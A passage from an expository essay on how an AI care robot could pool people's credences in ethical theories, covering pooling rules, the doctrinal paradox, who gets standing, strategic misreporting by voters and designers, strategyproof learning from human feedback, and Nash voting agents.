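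Logarithmic pooling handles new arguments better than averaging does. Suppose two residents have credences of 0.2 and 0.8 in deontology, and both hear an argument that they think quadruples the odds in its favour. Their credences rise to 0.5 and about 0.94, which average 0.72. But if the designer averages the original credences to get 0.5 and then applies the argument, the result is 0.8. With logarithmic pooling, the result is 0.8 in either order. *Information from coincidences* (2026) describes this pool as the only one that always agrees with Bayesian updating in this way. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) adds that when the designer removes a theory from the list, the ratios between the remaining pooled credences are the same whether the removal comes before or after pooling.

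*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) states that no formula has both advantages unless it copies one person's credences. It also reports several statisticians' reply that the pooled credences aren't anybody's beliefs, so they need not behave like beliefs. That reply seems right if the credences represent population shares, but it is less convincing if the robot is supposed to act as one well-informed person would.

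Dietrich and List think linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of getting at the truth. In *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, Pettigrew (2017) argues against the second claim. If a group adopts anything other than a linear pool, there is some other set of credences that every member expects to be more accurate. In their survey *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) conclude that no single method suits every occasion.

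For the care robot, linear pooling looks like the sensible default. Its failure with new arguments matters only if the designer revises the pooled credences without asking people again, whereas the designer has to decide how to divide up the theories as soon as they write the list.

### Pool first or vote first

The designer could also let each person apply their own credences and then vote on the action. Suppose three people have credences of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 in a theory that favours option A, and give the rest to a theory that favours B. The same amount is at stake under each theory. The first two people choose A and the third chooses B, so A wins. But the average credence in the theory that favours A is 0.43, so a robot that averages the credences first chooses B.

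A majority vote treats a credence of 0.6 the same as one of 0.99. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) gives this loss of information as a reason for linear pooling, which averages people's credences. For example, two people might have credence 0.6 in a theory that favours option A and 0.4 in a theory that favours option B, while a third has credences of 0.1 and 0.9. If each theory scores its favourite option 1 and the other option 0, the first two people each prefer A by 0.2 and the third prefers B by 0.8. A majority vote would choose A, but on average the group prefers B by about 0.13.

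The order of the steps makes no difference if people submit these margins instead of votes. Under MEC, averaging everyone's expected choiceworthiness for an option gives the same total as averaging their credences and then computing expected choiceworthiness:

Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ cᵢ(t) × t(a) = Σₜ c(t) × t(a)

So the conflict comes from turning each person's credences into a single vote before combining them. Median pooling has a similar effect. In the example the median credence is 0.6, so the robot chooses A even if it pools the credences first.

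This conflict resembles the *doctrinal paradox*, which legal scholars noticed in courts with several judges. Suppose everyone agrees that the care robot should report the resident only if both a risk to health can override a confidence and the nurse is entitled to know.

| | Health can override a confidence | The nurse is entitled to know | Report her |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | yes | yes | yes |
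| Second person | yes | no | no |
| Third person | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A majority accepts each reason for reporting, but a majority opposes reporting. The designer has to decide whether to combine people's reasons or their conclusions, which is also the choice between pooling credences and counting votes on actions. The two methods give different results in the court's case because majority voting ignores how each person's answers fit together, and in the example with credences because it ignores how confident each person is.

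Dietrich and List (2014) extend their theory in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* to cases where some claims are more basic than others. Their *premise-based* approach pools the basic claims first and uses the results to constrain the rest. A designer who pools credences in theories and then works out the action follows the same idea.

Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, warn that a compromise on values may not produce decisions people would accept as a compromise. They describe a family of methods that pick the result closest to everyone's views, with a parameter p that controls how much large disagreements count. Applied to the credences in this example, such a method picks the c that minimises

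(Σ |c − cᵢ|^p)^(1/p), summing over all people i.

With p = 1, the combined credence is the median, 0.6, and the robot chooses A. With p = 2, it is the average, 0.43, and the robot chooses B. As p grows without limit, the method minimises the largest disagreement with any one person. The combined credence is then 0.35, halfway between the extremes, and the robot again chooses B. Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend a high p for decisions that matter greatly to a small group, such as replacing stairs with ramps.

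They also suggest choosing the pooled values that lead to decisions differing least from the ones individuals would make. In the example, any credence above 0.5 works because it leads to choosing A, which differs from one person's choice, while B differs from two people's.

Whether a designer should pool first depends on why the third person is confident. Confidence that comes from having thought harder about the question is evidence the designer should use, but averaging also gives extra weight to someone who is just stubborn.

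### Who counts, and how to ask them

The discussion so far takes the list of people and their answers as given. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum (not Kevin Baum, who wrote with Slavkovik) argues that designers must make three moral decisions before any AI can follow society's views: whose views count (*standing*), how to find out what those views are (*measurement*), and how to combine them (*aggregation*).

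Who has standing can change the result even in a group of three. If the daughter has no say because she doesn't live in the home, the linear pool gives deontology 0.4 and the other theories 0.3 each. The robot then keeps silent under My Favourite Theory, whereas it would report if she were included. A real home would also have to decide whether to count residents with dementia, night staff and people who will move in next year.

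Baum gives the larger examples of children under 15, who make up about a quarter of humanity, and future generations, who could vastly outnumber everyone alive. People tend to care less about distant events, so an AI that learns only from the living may neglect people who don't exist yet. Giving them standing would require someone to guess their views, since nobody can ask them.

Moral views are hard to measure because people don't have one fixed set of them. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The annual rates ranged from −6%, at which future gains and losses matter more than present ones, to infinity, at which they don't matter at all. Much of the variation seemed to come from how the researchers measured the rates. Baum also describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car would speed if it learned her values from her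 driving but save energy if it learned them from a questionnaire, so the designer has to decide which behaviour shows her real values.

Another problem is that people may understand the terms in a questionnaire about ethical theories differently. Abia Alonso and colleagues point out that some people connect security with gun control and others with owning a gun. Similarly, two residents could each put 0.5 on deontology while one means that robots must never lie and the other means that they must obey the nurse. The average of their credences would then represent neither resident's view. Treating the two meanings as separate theories would help, but under logarithmic pooling it would also change the credences in the other theories.

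*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study of how people would allocate donated kidneys, found that participants' moral reasoning varied in ways surveys often miss. It suggests combining interviews with citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses a question and looks for agreement. Baum is more doubtful about discussion because it can lead to groupthink. He also doubts that people's views always improve when they think them through, and gives the example of a philosopher whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that humanity should die out.

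Baum's example of bad aggregation is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter. A small group of users taught it to be obscene by messaging it repeatedly. Tay's design gave the most persistent users the most influence over what it learned, though nobody at Microsoft had chosen to do that.

Baum concludes that designers can't "let the AI figure it out". An AI could hold a vote on who should have standing, but somebody would first have to decide who takes part in that vote.

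Another option is to sort people into groups with similar priorities instead of pooling everyone together. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, learning separate value weights and behaviour for each group. They assume that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how important they consider it. The method could suit robots that each serve one resident, but it doesn't help when a single robot has to decide whether to tell the nurse, since the resident and the nurse may belong to different groups.

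### The case for asking people anyway

Conitzer and colleagues expect three benefits from consulting many people: a fairer system, more accurate answers to factual questions, and wider acceptance of the result. Baum notices a tension between the arguments from fairness and accuracy when the questions are moral. To show that crowds give better moral answers, designers need a standard for what counts as better, but consulting people was supposed to be fairer because it kept designers from imposing their own standard.

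Baum and Slavkovik argue that combining people's views only moves moral judgement elsewhere. In their example, a content moderation system must decide whether to remove a famous photograph of a naked child burned by napalm in the Vietnam War. Public access and historical memory support leaving it up, but protecting children counts against it. Removing it protects children but suppresses history. If an option is acceptable when at least two considerations support it, the system must leave the photograph up. If any objection is a veto, neither option is acceptable. People could vote on how much each consideration matters without settling which rule to use.

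Following the economist Amartya Sen, Baum and Slavkovik also argue that some decisions should be left to the individual rather than put to a vote. If someone wants their own phone to block nude images, the average opinion of other users is irrelevant. A resident could make a similar claim about her confidential medical information, but pooling credences gives her no special authority over it.

Their argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks a survey makes the designer neutral, but it doesn't show that the survey is pointless, and they don't claim that it does. Seth Baum concedes that consulting people can reduce how far designers impose their own views. A home can also publish its rules about whose views count and how to combine them before anyone knows which action the rules will favour in a particular case, so that people can object to the rules.

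Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, look for a stronger defence. If designers knew the correct moral rules, they could justify a robot's behaviour by pointing to them. Because they don't, there is a gap in the justification, and supporters of democratic methods hope to fill it by giving everyone affected a say. The most promising reason, Steingrüber and Baum think, is that otherwise some people would coerce others through the AI. They imagine a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat because of its designers' values. For this defence to work, its supporters must show four things:

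1. People can coerce users through an AI's moral rules.
2. This coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process can justify it.
4. Relying on experts can't prevent it.

Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with all four. The assistant coerces nobody if its users can easily buy meat another way, so several different assistants might solve the problem without a vote. A democratic process also makes assumptions that some of the people affected may reject, such as that everyone's vote should be equal. Experts could also try to justify an AI's rules through a method designed for moral uncertainty, such as MEC.

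The care home example supports the democratic argument better than the shopping assistant does, because a resident who dislikes the robot's ethics may have nowhere else to go. It also shows that the appeal to MEC is incomplete, since somebody has to supply the credences. If only the designer supplies them, the robot still treats residents according to the designer's views.

Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgement and public input. Voting over people's credences is one such mixture, in which philosophers describe the theories, residents and staff say how plausible they find them, and the designer chooses the voting rule. This leaves most of the technical power with people the residents didn't choose, which is a reason to let residents question the list of theories as well as state their credences.

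### Adjusting the credences to the situation

People usually give their credences in answer to general questions or simple dilemmas, so Szabo and Modgil adjust them to the situation, as they do for the firefighting robot. In general, they use *contextual features*, which are numbers g(a, t) greater than 0 and at most 1 that measure how far the situation supports relying on theory t's evaluation of option a. The result is a *credence profile*, with a separate credence function for each option.

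They offer two ways to calculate it. *Prod* multiplies the original credence by every relevant feature:

cₐ(t) = α × g₁(a, t) × … × gₘ(a, t) × c(t)

*Mini* takes the smallest of these numbers, so a high value can't make up for a low one:

cₐ(t) = α × min(g₁(a, t), …, gₘ(a, t), c(t))

In both formulas, α rescales the credences for each option so that they sum to 1.

In the hospital fire, the forecast of the blockade is unreliable, so utilitarianism has a feature of 0.1 for the room with the insulin. Every other feature is 1. The original credences are 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. For the room with the insulin, prod changes them to 0.13 and 0.87, as before, and mini changes them to 0.2 and 0.8. For the patient's room, both methods leave them unchanged.

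Szabo and Modgil give the insulin room a score of 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, and the patient's room 0 and 3. With mini, the insulin room gets 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the patient's room gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. The original credences also favour the patient, by 1.2 to 0.6. The adjustment would change the robot's choice if the patient's room scored 1 under deontology instead of 3. The original credences would then favour the insulin by 0.6 to 0.4, while the adjusted ones would favour the patient by 0.4 to 0.2.

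They also give reasons other than limited computing power for adjusting credences. Rule-based theories can fail in new situations, as when a ban on vehicles in a park keeps out an ambulance. Adding an option to the original dilemma can also change people's judgments. People might tell a self-driving car to sacrifice its passenger to save three pedestrians, but feel differently if it could instead scrape along a wall and injure one person on each side.

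Adjusting credences option by option can make an option lose even though every theory prefers it. A simple case with two theories and two options, a and b, shows why.

| | Score of a | Credence for a | Score of b | Credence for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Theory 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both theories score a one point higher. But a's total is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and b's is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, so the agent chooses b. If the two options had the same credences, whatever they were, a would win by exactly one point. The difference between the totals has two parts:

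Σ cₐ(t) × (t(a) − t(b)) + Σ (cₐ(t) − c_b(t)) × t(b), summing over all t in T.

The first part measures how much the theories prefer a and equals 1. The second comes entirely from the change in credences and equals −0.4 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 = −3.2.

Szabo and Modgil prove that MEC can violate the Pareto condition in this way with either prod or mini. The proof works because a suitable set of features can turn the original credences into any credence profile. An agent can then judge *a* mostly by a theory that gives it a low score and *b* mostly by a theory that gives it a higher one.

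They say this is a form of Simpson's paradox, not a defect, and compare it to admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Women had a lower admission rate than men overall because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Within individual departments, the gap mostly disappeared or reversed. The arithmetic is similar here, with theories in place of departments and credences in place of the shares of applicants. But the overall figure at Berkeley was misleading, and people had to look at the departments separately to find out whether they favoured men. If the comparison supports either option here, it supports the one that is better according to every theory.

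The result also depends on where the zero falls on each theory's scale. Subtracting 9 from both of theory 1's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, but a then wins by 1.9 to 0.5. If the credences were the same for both options, moving the zero would not change which option wins. Szabo and Modgil's method therefore needs scores with a meaningful zero, which many cardinal theories don't have.

Their concern is still partly justified. In their own example of a Pareto violation, both theories favor the insulin room because of the same unreliable forecast, so a robot shouldn't trust that agreement much. But the doubt is about a fact, and the method lowers the credence in a moral theory instead.

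A designer could put the doubt into the scores instead. In that example, the insulin room scores 1 and 4 under the two theories, the patient's room scores 0 and 3, and the original credences are 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the blockade has a 50% chance of continuing, and the insulin is worth nothing if it ends. The insulin room's expected scores fall to 0.5 and 2, so the patient's room now scores higher under the second theory. With the original credences applied to both options, the patient's room wins by 1.2 to 1.1, and the robot saves the patient without overriding a ranking that both theories share. The designer still has to estimate the chance that the blockade continues, but people can later check whether it did, whereas they can't check a reliability score of 0.1 for utilitarianism that way.

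## How such a vote can be manipulated

In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If a voting rule doesn't use chance, lets voters hold any ranking and can produce at least three outcomes, then it either is a dictatorship or sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting. A rule that never lets a voter gain this way is *strategyproof*.

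The robot computes each theory's verdicts, so the theories can't vote strategically. Ecoffet and Lehman consider computing a theory's preferences more straightforward, at least in principle, than getting people to reveal their real ones. The theorem does apply to the residents, because the whole procedure turns their reports into an action. That makes them voters even though they submit credences instead of rankings. The designers don't vote, but they can change the result through the scoring functions they write and the theories and options they list.

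Conitzer and colleagues point out that people may have less reason to misreport if they don't know what others think or which rule will combine their answers. But a designer often can't keep people from knowing these things, and a care home that publishes its rules so that residents can object to them loses part of this protection.

### Exaggerating a credence

Suppose the care robot can only report the resident or keep silent. Reporting scores 11 points higher than silence under utilitarianism, and silence scores 9 points higher than reporting under deontology. Under MEC, the robot reports if the pooled credence in utilitarianism is above 0.45.

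Five people have credences of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in utilitarianism. The mean is 0.40, so the robot keeps silent. The person with a credence of 0.6 wants it to report, so they claim a credence of 1.0. This raises the mean to 0.48, and the robot reports. If the designer uses the median instead, the pooled credence stays at 0.40 despite the lie, and the robot keeps silent.

The others can exaggerate too. If everyone exaggerates as much as possible, the three people who want silence say 0 and the two who want reporting say 1. The mean is then the share of people who want reporting, and it no longer reflects how confident anyone is.

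*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that explains the difference between the mean and the median. A rule is strategyproof if each person in effect faces a menu of results that depends only on other people's reports, and an honest report always gets them the item they like best. Suppose the last person's honest report is 0.6. With the median, the other four reports give that person a menu from 0.3 to 0.4, and an honest report produces 0.4, the closest item to 0.6. With the mean, the menu runs from 0.28 to 0.48, so the closest item is 0.48, but an honest report produces only 0.40.

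The median is strategyproof when people's preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each person has an ideal pooled credence and likes the result less the further it is from that ideal. With two theories and MEC, this condition can hold even if people care only about what the robot does. In the earlier example, reporting, pressing her and silence score 10, 8 and 0 under utilitarianism, and 0, 6 and 10 under deontology. The robot keeps silent if the pooled credence in utilitarianism is below 1/3, presses her if it is between 1/3 and 3/4, and reports if it is higher. Someone with a credence of 0.9 who judges the options by these scores ranks reporting first, pressing her second and silence last, so they never gain by pulling the median down. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, because these scores rule out some rankings, such as any that puts pressing her last.

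A real person may still hold such a ranking. Suppose a daughter has 0.8 credence in utilitarianism and wants the robot to report, but thinks that pressing her sick mother is the worst option. The other four people have credences of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. If she is honest, the median is 0.6 and the robot presses her mother. If she claims a credence of 0, the median is 0.3 and the robot keeps silent, which she prefers.

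The median also doesn't stop people from voting more than once. If the person with a credence of 0.6 opens two extra accounts and honestly enters 0.6 in each, the median of the seven entries is 0.5, and the robot in the two-option case reports. Conitzer and colleagues call a rule *false-name-proof* if nobody can benefit in this way, and note that this matters for votes held over the internet.

### Truthful pooling with more theories

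With two theories, a designer can use a strategyproof rule without letting a bare majority give its theory all the credence. Hervé Moulin's work on medians implies that a rule that treats everyone alike and has no sudden jumps is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of the n real reports and n + 1 fixed "phantom" reports. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* proves that such a rule is also proportional if and only if the phantoms are evenly spaced. Under a proportional rule, when each person is certain of one theory, each theory's credence equals the share of people who are certain of it. For the five people above, the phantoms are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the pooled credence is 0.40 with or without the exaggeration.

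With three or more theories, the designer can use Independent Markets, the method that moves the phantoms until the medians sum to 1. Here "strategyproof" means that a lie can't reduce the total distance between a person's true credences and the pooled ones:

Σ |c(t) − cᵢ(t)|, summing over all t in T.

In the earlier pooling example with the resident, her daughter and the nurse, the daughter can bring the linear pool closer to her true credences by lying about them. Her true credences are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If she reports them honestly, the linear pool is about 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, at a distance of 0.4 from hers. If she claims to be certain of utilitarianism, the linear pool becomes 0.53, 0.27 and 0.20, and the distance falls to 0.13. Independent Markets gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 in both cases.

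Preventing manipulation in this way can leave the result further from everyone's credences than it needs to be. Suppose one person has credences of 0.8 in utilitarianism and 0.2 in deontology, and another has 0.8 in utilitarianism and 0.2 in the ethics of care. Independent Markets gives the three theories 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, even though both people put utilitarianism at 0.8. The linear pool of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 is closer to both people's credences. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* proves that only one rule with moving phantoms always gives a result that can't be brought closer to one person's report without moving it further from someone else's. That rule minimises the total distance to everyone's reports, but it isn't proportional, because a bare majority can determine the whole result.

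de Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, looked for a way out. They found strategyproof rules for three or more alternatives that don't use moving phantoms, which settled an open question. But they also proved that the known limits on how close moving-phantom rules can get to a fair share apply to every strategyproof rule that treats all people alike, treats all alternatives alike and has no sudden jumps.

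The guarantee also depends on people weighing every theory equally when they measure distance. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* notes that the guarantee fails for single-peaked preferences in general, as the last example can show. If the second person copies the first person's report, the pool becomes 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The pool is 0.4 from her true credences whether or not she does this, but if she cares even slightly more about utilitarianism's share than about the others, she prefers the result she gets by misreporting.

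A strategyproof method of pooling credences doesn't make the robot's choice strategyproof. Suppose three people are each certain of a different theory, and the robot follows My Favourite Theory, with ties going to utilitarianism. Independent Markets gives each theory 1/3, so the robot follows utilitarianism and reports. The person who believes in the ethics of care ranks reporting last. If she claims to be certain of deontology, the pooled credences move further from her real ones, but deontology wins and the robot keeps silent, which she prefers.

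### Inflating a theory's scores

Whoever writes a theory's scoring function can change the result without changing the credences. In Ecoffet and Lehman's example, a trolley will hit several people unless the agent flips a switch, which sends it towards one person instead. With five people on the track, utilitarianism scores flipping the switch −1 and doing nothing −5. Deontology scores flipping the switch −1 and doing nothing 0. Under MEC, the agent flips the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above 20%. If the designer changes deontology's score for flipping the switch from −1 to −10, the threshold rises to about 71%.

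Nobody could prove that this designer lied, because a theory's unit is arbitrary. Rescaling the scores removes the effect.

Giving every theory the same range of scores doesn't stop a designer from changing the gaps between a theory's scores. Suppose the care robot has credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in utilitarianism, deontology and the ethics of care, and uses the scores from the earlier MEC example. The option of pressing her wins with 7.8 points, against 5 for reporting. If the designer lowers utilitarianism's score for pressing her from 8 to 0, that option drops to 3.8 and reporting wins. Every theory's scores still run from 0 to 10, so equalizing the ranges changes nothing. Variance voting also switches to reporting.

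However, changing the scoring function leaves evidence in the code. A utilitarian who reads it can ask why getting the resident to tell the nurse herself scores no better than silence. Outsiders can check a published scoring function against what the theory implies, but they can't check a resident's credence this way.

### Splitting theories and adding options

A designer can also change the result by deciding what counts as one theory. In *quadratic voting*, casting v votes uses v² credits, so a theory with b credits can cast √b votes. Suppose each theory gets credits equal to its credence, 0.4 for deontology and 0.6 for utilitarianism, and there is only one decision to vote on. Deontology casts √0.4 ≈ 0.63 votes for doing nothing, and utilitarianism casts √0.6 ≈ 0.77 for flipping the switch, so the agent flips it.

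Now the designer distinguishes two versions of deontology, each with 20% credence, which both favour doing nothing. Each gets √0.2 ≈ 0.45 votes, for a total of 0.89 against 0.77, and the agent does nothing. In general, splitting a theory with credence c into k equal variants gives it √(kc) votes. A view with 10% credence could beat one with 90% if it were split into eleven equal variants.

Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence afterwards. With a budget of 1, undivided deontology contributes 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and its two variants contribute 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4. The totals match because the votes are multiplied by the credences themselves, and the variants' credences add up to the original theory's. With the other method, the agent adds square roots, and the square roots of two parts always sum to more than the square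 root of the whole.

The fix works only if the variants agree about the case at hand and their credences add up to the original figure. Questionnaire answers may not meet the second condition, because someone with no idea which theory is right might divide their credence evenly over the list. They would give deontology 1/2 if the list has utilitarianism and one version of deontology, but a total of 2/3 if it has two versions of deontology.

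The outcome under My Favourite Theory depends on how one counts theories, so a manipulator would split a rival theory. In the care robot's first vote, dividing utilitarianism's credence of 0.45 into versions with 0.25 and 0.20 leaves deontology in the lead with 0.35, so the robot keeps silent.

Adding an option can have a similar effect, as adding the rude version of pressing the resident did under the Borda rule. For variance voting, Ecoffet and Lehman add a "doomsday" option to the trolley case, which utilitarianism scores −300 and deontology −10. With only the two original options, variance voting in a single decision follows whichever theory has more credence. With the doomsday option, the gap between flipping the switch and doing nothing shrinks to about 0.03 standard deviations for utilitarianism but only to 0.22 for deontology. The agent now flips the switch only if utilitarianism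 has at least about 89% of the credence, even though neither theory favors doomsday.

The agent could first delete any option that every theory scores below the same alternative. That works here, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend it to more complicated cases. For example, if deontology scored the extra option 0.1, slightly above doing nothing, the agent would have to keep it, and utilitarianism would then need about 99% of the credence.

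No rule in this table is safe from all three kinds of interference by a designer:

| Rule | Multiplying one theory's scores by ten | Splitting a theory into identical variants | Adding an option that doesn't win |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | No effect | Can change the choice | No effect |
| MEC | Can change the choice | No effect | No effect |
| Borda rule | No effect | No effect | Can change the choice |
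| Variance voting | No effect | No effect | Can change the choice |

A team that chooses both the voting rule and the inputs can pick the rule that suits the interference it plans. A home could reduce this risk by settling the rule before anyone writes the scores and lists, or by having different people choose the rule and the inputs.

### Strategic answers in reinforcement learning

Most recent work on strategic feedback to AI systems concerns preferences, not credences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that learns from k human labellers. Each labeller compares n pairs of behaviours and picks the one they prefer in each pair. A labeller's real score for a behaviour is a weighted sum of its features, and the larger the difference in scores, the more reliably they pick the higher-scoring behaviour. The system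 should maximise the labellers' average score, but each labeller wants to maximise their own and can answer as if they had different weights.

Two existing training methods provably reward labellers for misreporting their preferences. Suppose one labeller cares only about the first of two features and the other only about the second. Behaviour A has 1/2 of each feature, and behaviour B has 3/4 of the first and none of the second. If both answer honestly, A wins because their scores for it add up to 1, compared with 3/4 for B. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, A's total falls to 1/2 while B's stays at 3/4, so B wins. By her real preferences, her score rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

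In the worst case, a single labeller who lies can do almost unlimited damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct an example in which all labellers but one mildly favour A. B is worth almost nothing to anyone, but it has a large amount of a third feature, which nobody cares about. The remaining labeller gets a tiny benefit from B, so she claims to care about the third feature as strongly as the system allows. Her claim outweighs everyone else's honest answers, and the system chooses B. The example requires the others' preferences to be so weak that one maximal claim exceeds all of them together.

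They also use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with k labellers, any fully strategyproof method achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average score. A dictatorship, for instance, may choose the dictator's favourite even when everyone else ranks it last and nearly agrees on another option. Lotteries don't help, because a strategyproof lottery can only mix dictatorships with rules that always choose between the same two options. If everyone has a different favourite but the same excellent second choice, such a lottery will rarely pick the second choice.

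One proposed remedy gives up a little strategyproofness. The system estimates each labeller's weights, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic values within the margins. The most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons roughly halves it. This guarantee requires each labeller's comparisons to cover everything the system might do, not just the best behaviour.

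With d features and k labellers who each make n comparisons, the loss in average score is at most of the order of √(d/k) + k√(d/n). The first term comes from using medians instead of averages. The second comes from estimation errors, and if the number of labellers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep it constant.

The first part is too optimistic when opinions are lopsided, because the proof assumes that the median of many people's weights approaches the average. If 70% of people give a feature a weight of 0 and 30% give it a weight of 1, the median is 0 and the average is 0.3, no matter how many people take part. The remedy would then ignore a feature that matters a great deal to a minority.

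In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues identified a condition under which ordinary training approaches a strategyproof rule. The method they analyse pools everyone's answers without recording who gave them. If people always pick the option they prefer, and the training questions match those the system faces in use, the system behaves as if it answered each question by picking a labeller at random and following their choice. Nobody gains by lying, because each question has only two answers and a false answer can only raise the chance of the one the labeller likes less. If each labeller's share of the answers is the same for every question, the result is a random dictatorship.

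Real answers are noisy, which gives labellers a reason to exaggerate. A labeller who slightly prefers one output might honestly pick it 60% of the time. The more often she picks it, the more weight it gets in training, so exaggerating further always helps her. The difference from a random dictatorship shrinks exponentially as people's choices become more consistent, but it shrinks slowly if they are nearly indifferent on some questions.

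Wojtowicz and colleagues also measured how much welfare a random dictatorship would lose, compared with maximising average welfare, on four sets of real choices. The majority margin is the average difference between the shares of people on each side of a question.

| Choices about | Welfare lost | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
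| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems with self-driving cars | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss is largest on the trolley problems, where people disagree most. In theory it can approach 100%, because a small group may strongly favor something that a large majority mildly opposes.

### From preferences to credences

These results partly carry over to a vote among theories. A resident's expected choiceworthiness for an action has the same form as a labeller's score, with the theories' scores as the features and the resident's credences as the weights. Residents can therefore gain by exaggerating their credences when these are averaged, just as labellers can gain by exaggerating their preferences.

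But credences can't be negative and must sum to 1, which limits the damage. The labeller who pretended to dislike a feature couldn't give a theory negative credence. With linear pooling and equal weights, one person among k can change the pooled credence in any theory by at most 1/k. If all scores lie between 0 and 10, one resident in a home of 50 can overturn a lead of at most 0.4 points in expected choiceworthiness. This limit gives little protection if some theory has scores like −10,000.

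The remedy proposed by Kleine Buening and colleagues does not transfer well to this kind of vote, because it assumes that the system can adjust every feature independently of the others. If the features are an action's scores under each theory, some available action would have to get the top score under every theory, and there would be no dilemma to vote on.

The finding about consistent answers helps only if people vote directly on pairs of actions. If the designer instead infers credences from their answers, people can exaggerate by answering consistently. Someone who would honestly side with deontology in seven out of ten dilemmas can side with it in all ten and raise their estimated credence from 0.7 to 1.0.

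A labeller wants a particular result, whereas a resident who reports a credence may just want the robot to do what is right. If she thinks the others are as likely to be right as she is, she has no reason to try to outweigh their views. But residents who are convinced of different theories and want their share of influence have the same motive as the labellers. The designer can't reward honesty by paying for accuracy, as one could with weather forecasters, because no later event will show which theory was true.

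## Experiments with simulated agents

Ecoffet and Lehman built the first agents that learn to act on a credence-weighted vote among ethical theories. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. There is normally a single reward, but in their 2021 study each theory supplied its own, and a voting rule turned the theories' verdicts into one course of action.

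### Why a series of decisions is harder

Philosophers usually treat an option as a complete course of events, such as reporting the resident and everything that follows. A learning agent chooses one small action at a time, such as a step to the left, which matters mainly because of what it leads to. Scoring a step under a theory therefore requires a forecast of what the agent will do next, and that depends on later votes, which may go against the theory.

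One of Ecoffet and Lehman's test cases shows what goes wrong without a good forecast. A runaway trolley is heading for several people, and the agent can stop it by pushing a large man onto the track. A guard protects the man, so the agent must first lie to the guard. Suppose there are five people in the trolley's path and utilitarianism takes off 1 point for each person harmed. Deontology takes off 4 points for the push and an illustrative 0.5 for the lie. The credences are 0.4 in utilitarianism and 0.6 in deontology, and the agent weights each theory's score by its credence and adds the results.

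If each theory's forecast assumes that the theory will win later votes, the lie is worth a net four lives under utilitarianism. Weighted by credence, that gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for the lie, against 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from deontology, so the agent lies. But the push then loses by 1.6 to 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The result is worse than doing nothing under deontology and no better under utilitarianism. With a correct forecast, the lie has no value under utilitarianism because the push will lose anyway, so the agent doesn't lie.

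This mistake is known as the *illusion of control*. To avoid it, Ecoffet and Lehman define a theory's value for an action, Qₜ(s, a), as the total score expected under theory t if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the voting rule until the end. Agents trained by Q-learning, a standard method that calculates each theory's values as if the agent will follow that theory from then on, often lied to the guard and then failed to push. With the corrected values this happened only rarely, and Ecoffet and Lehman attribute those cases to imperfect training.

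### Nash voting

In Nash voting, a separate neural network votes on behalf of each theory:

1. At the start of an episode, each theory gets the same budget.
2. At every time step, its network gives each available action a number, positive to support it or negative to oppose it.
3. The agent multiplies the numbers by the theory's credence, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total.
4. The agent subtracts the cost of the votes from the budget. In the main experiments a vote costs its absolute size, so a vote of −2 costs 2. If a network tries to spend more than it has left, the agent shrinks its votes to fit, and the theory has no more votes in that episode.
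5. Training adjusts each network to raise its own theory's total score, while the other network does the same.

The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither network could do better by changing only its own votes. Ecoffet and Lehman also tried charging the square of each vote, as in quadratic voting, but training was less stable.

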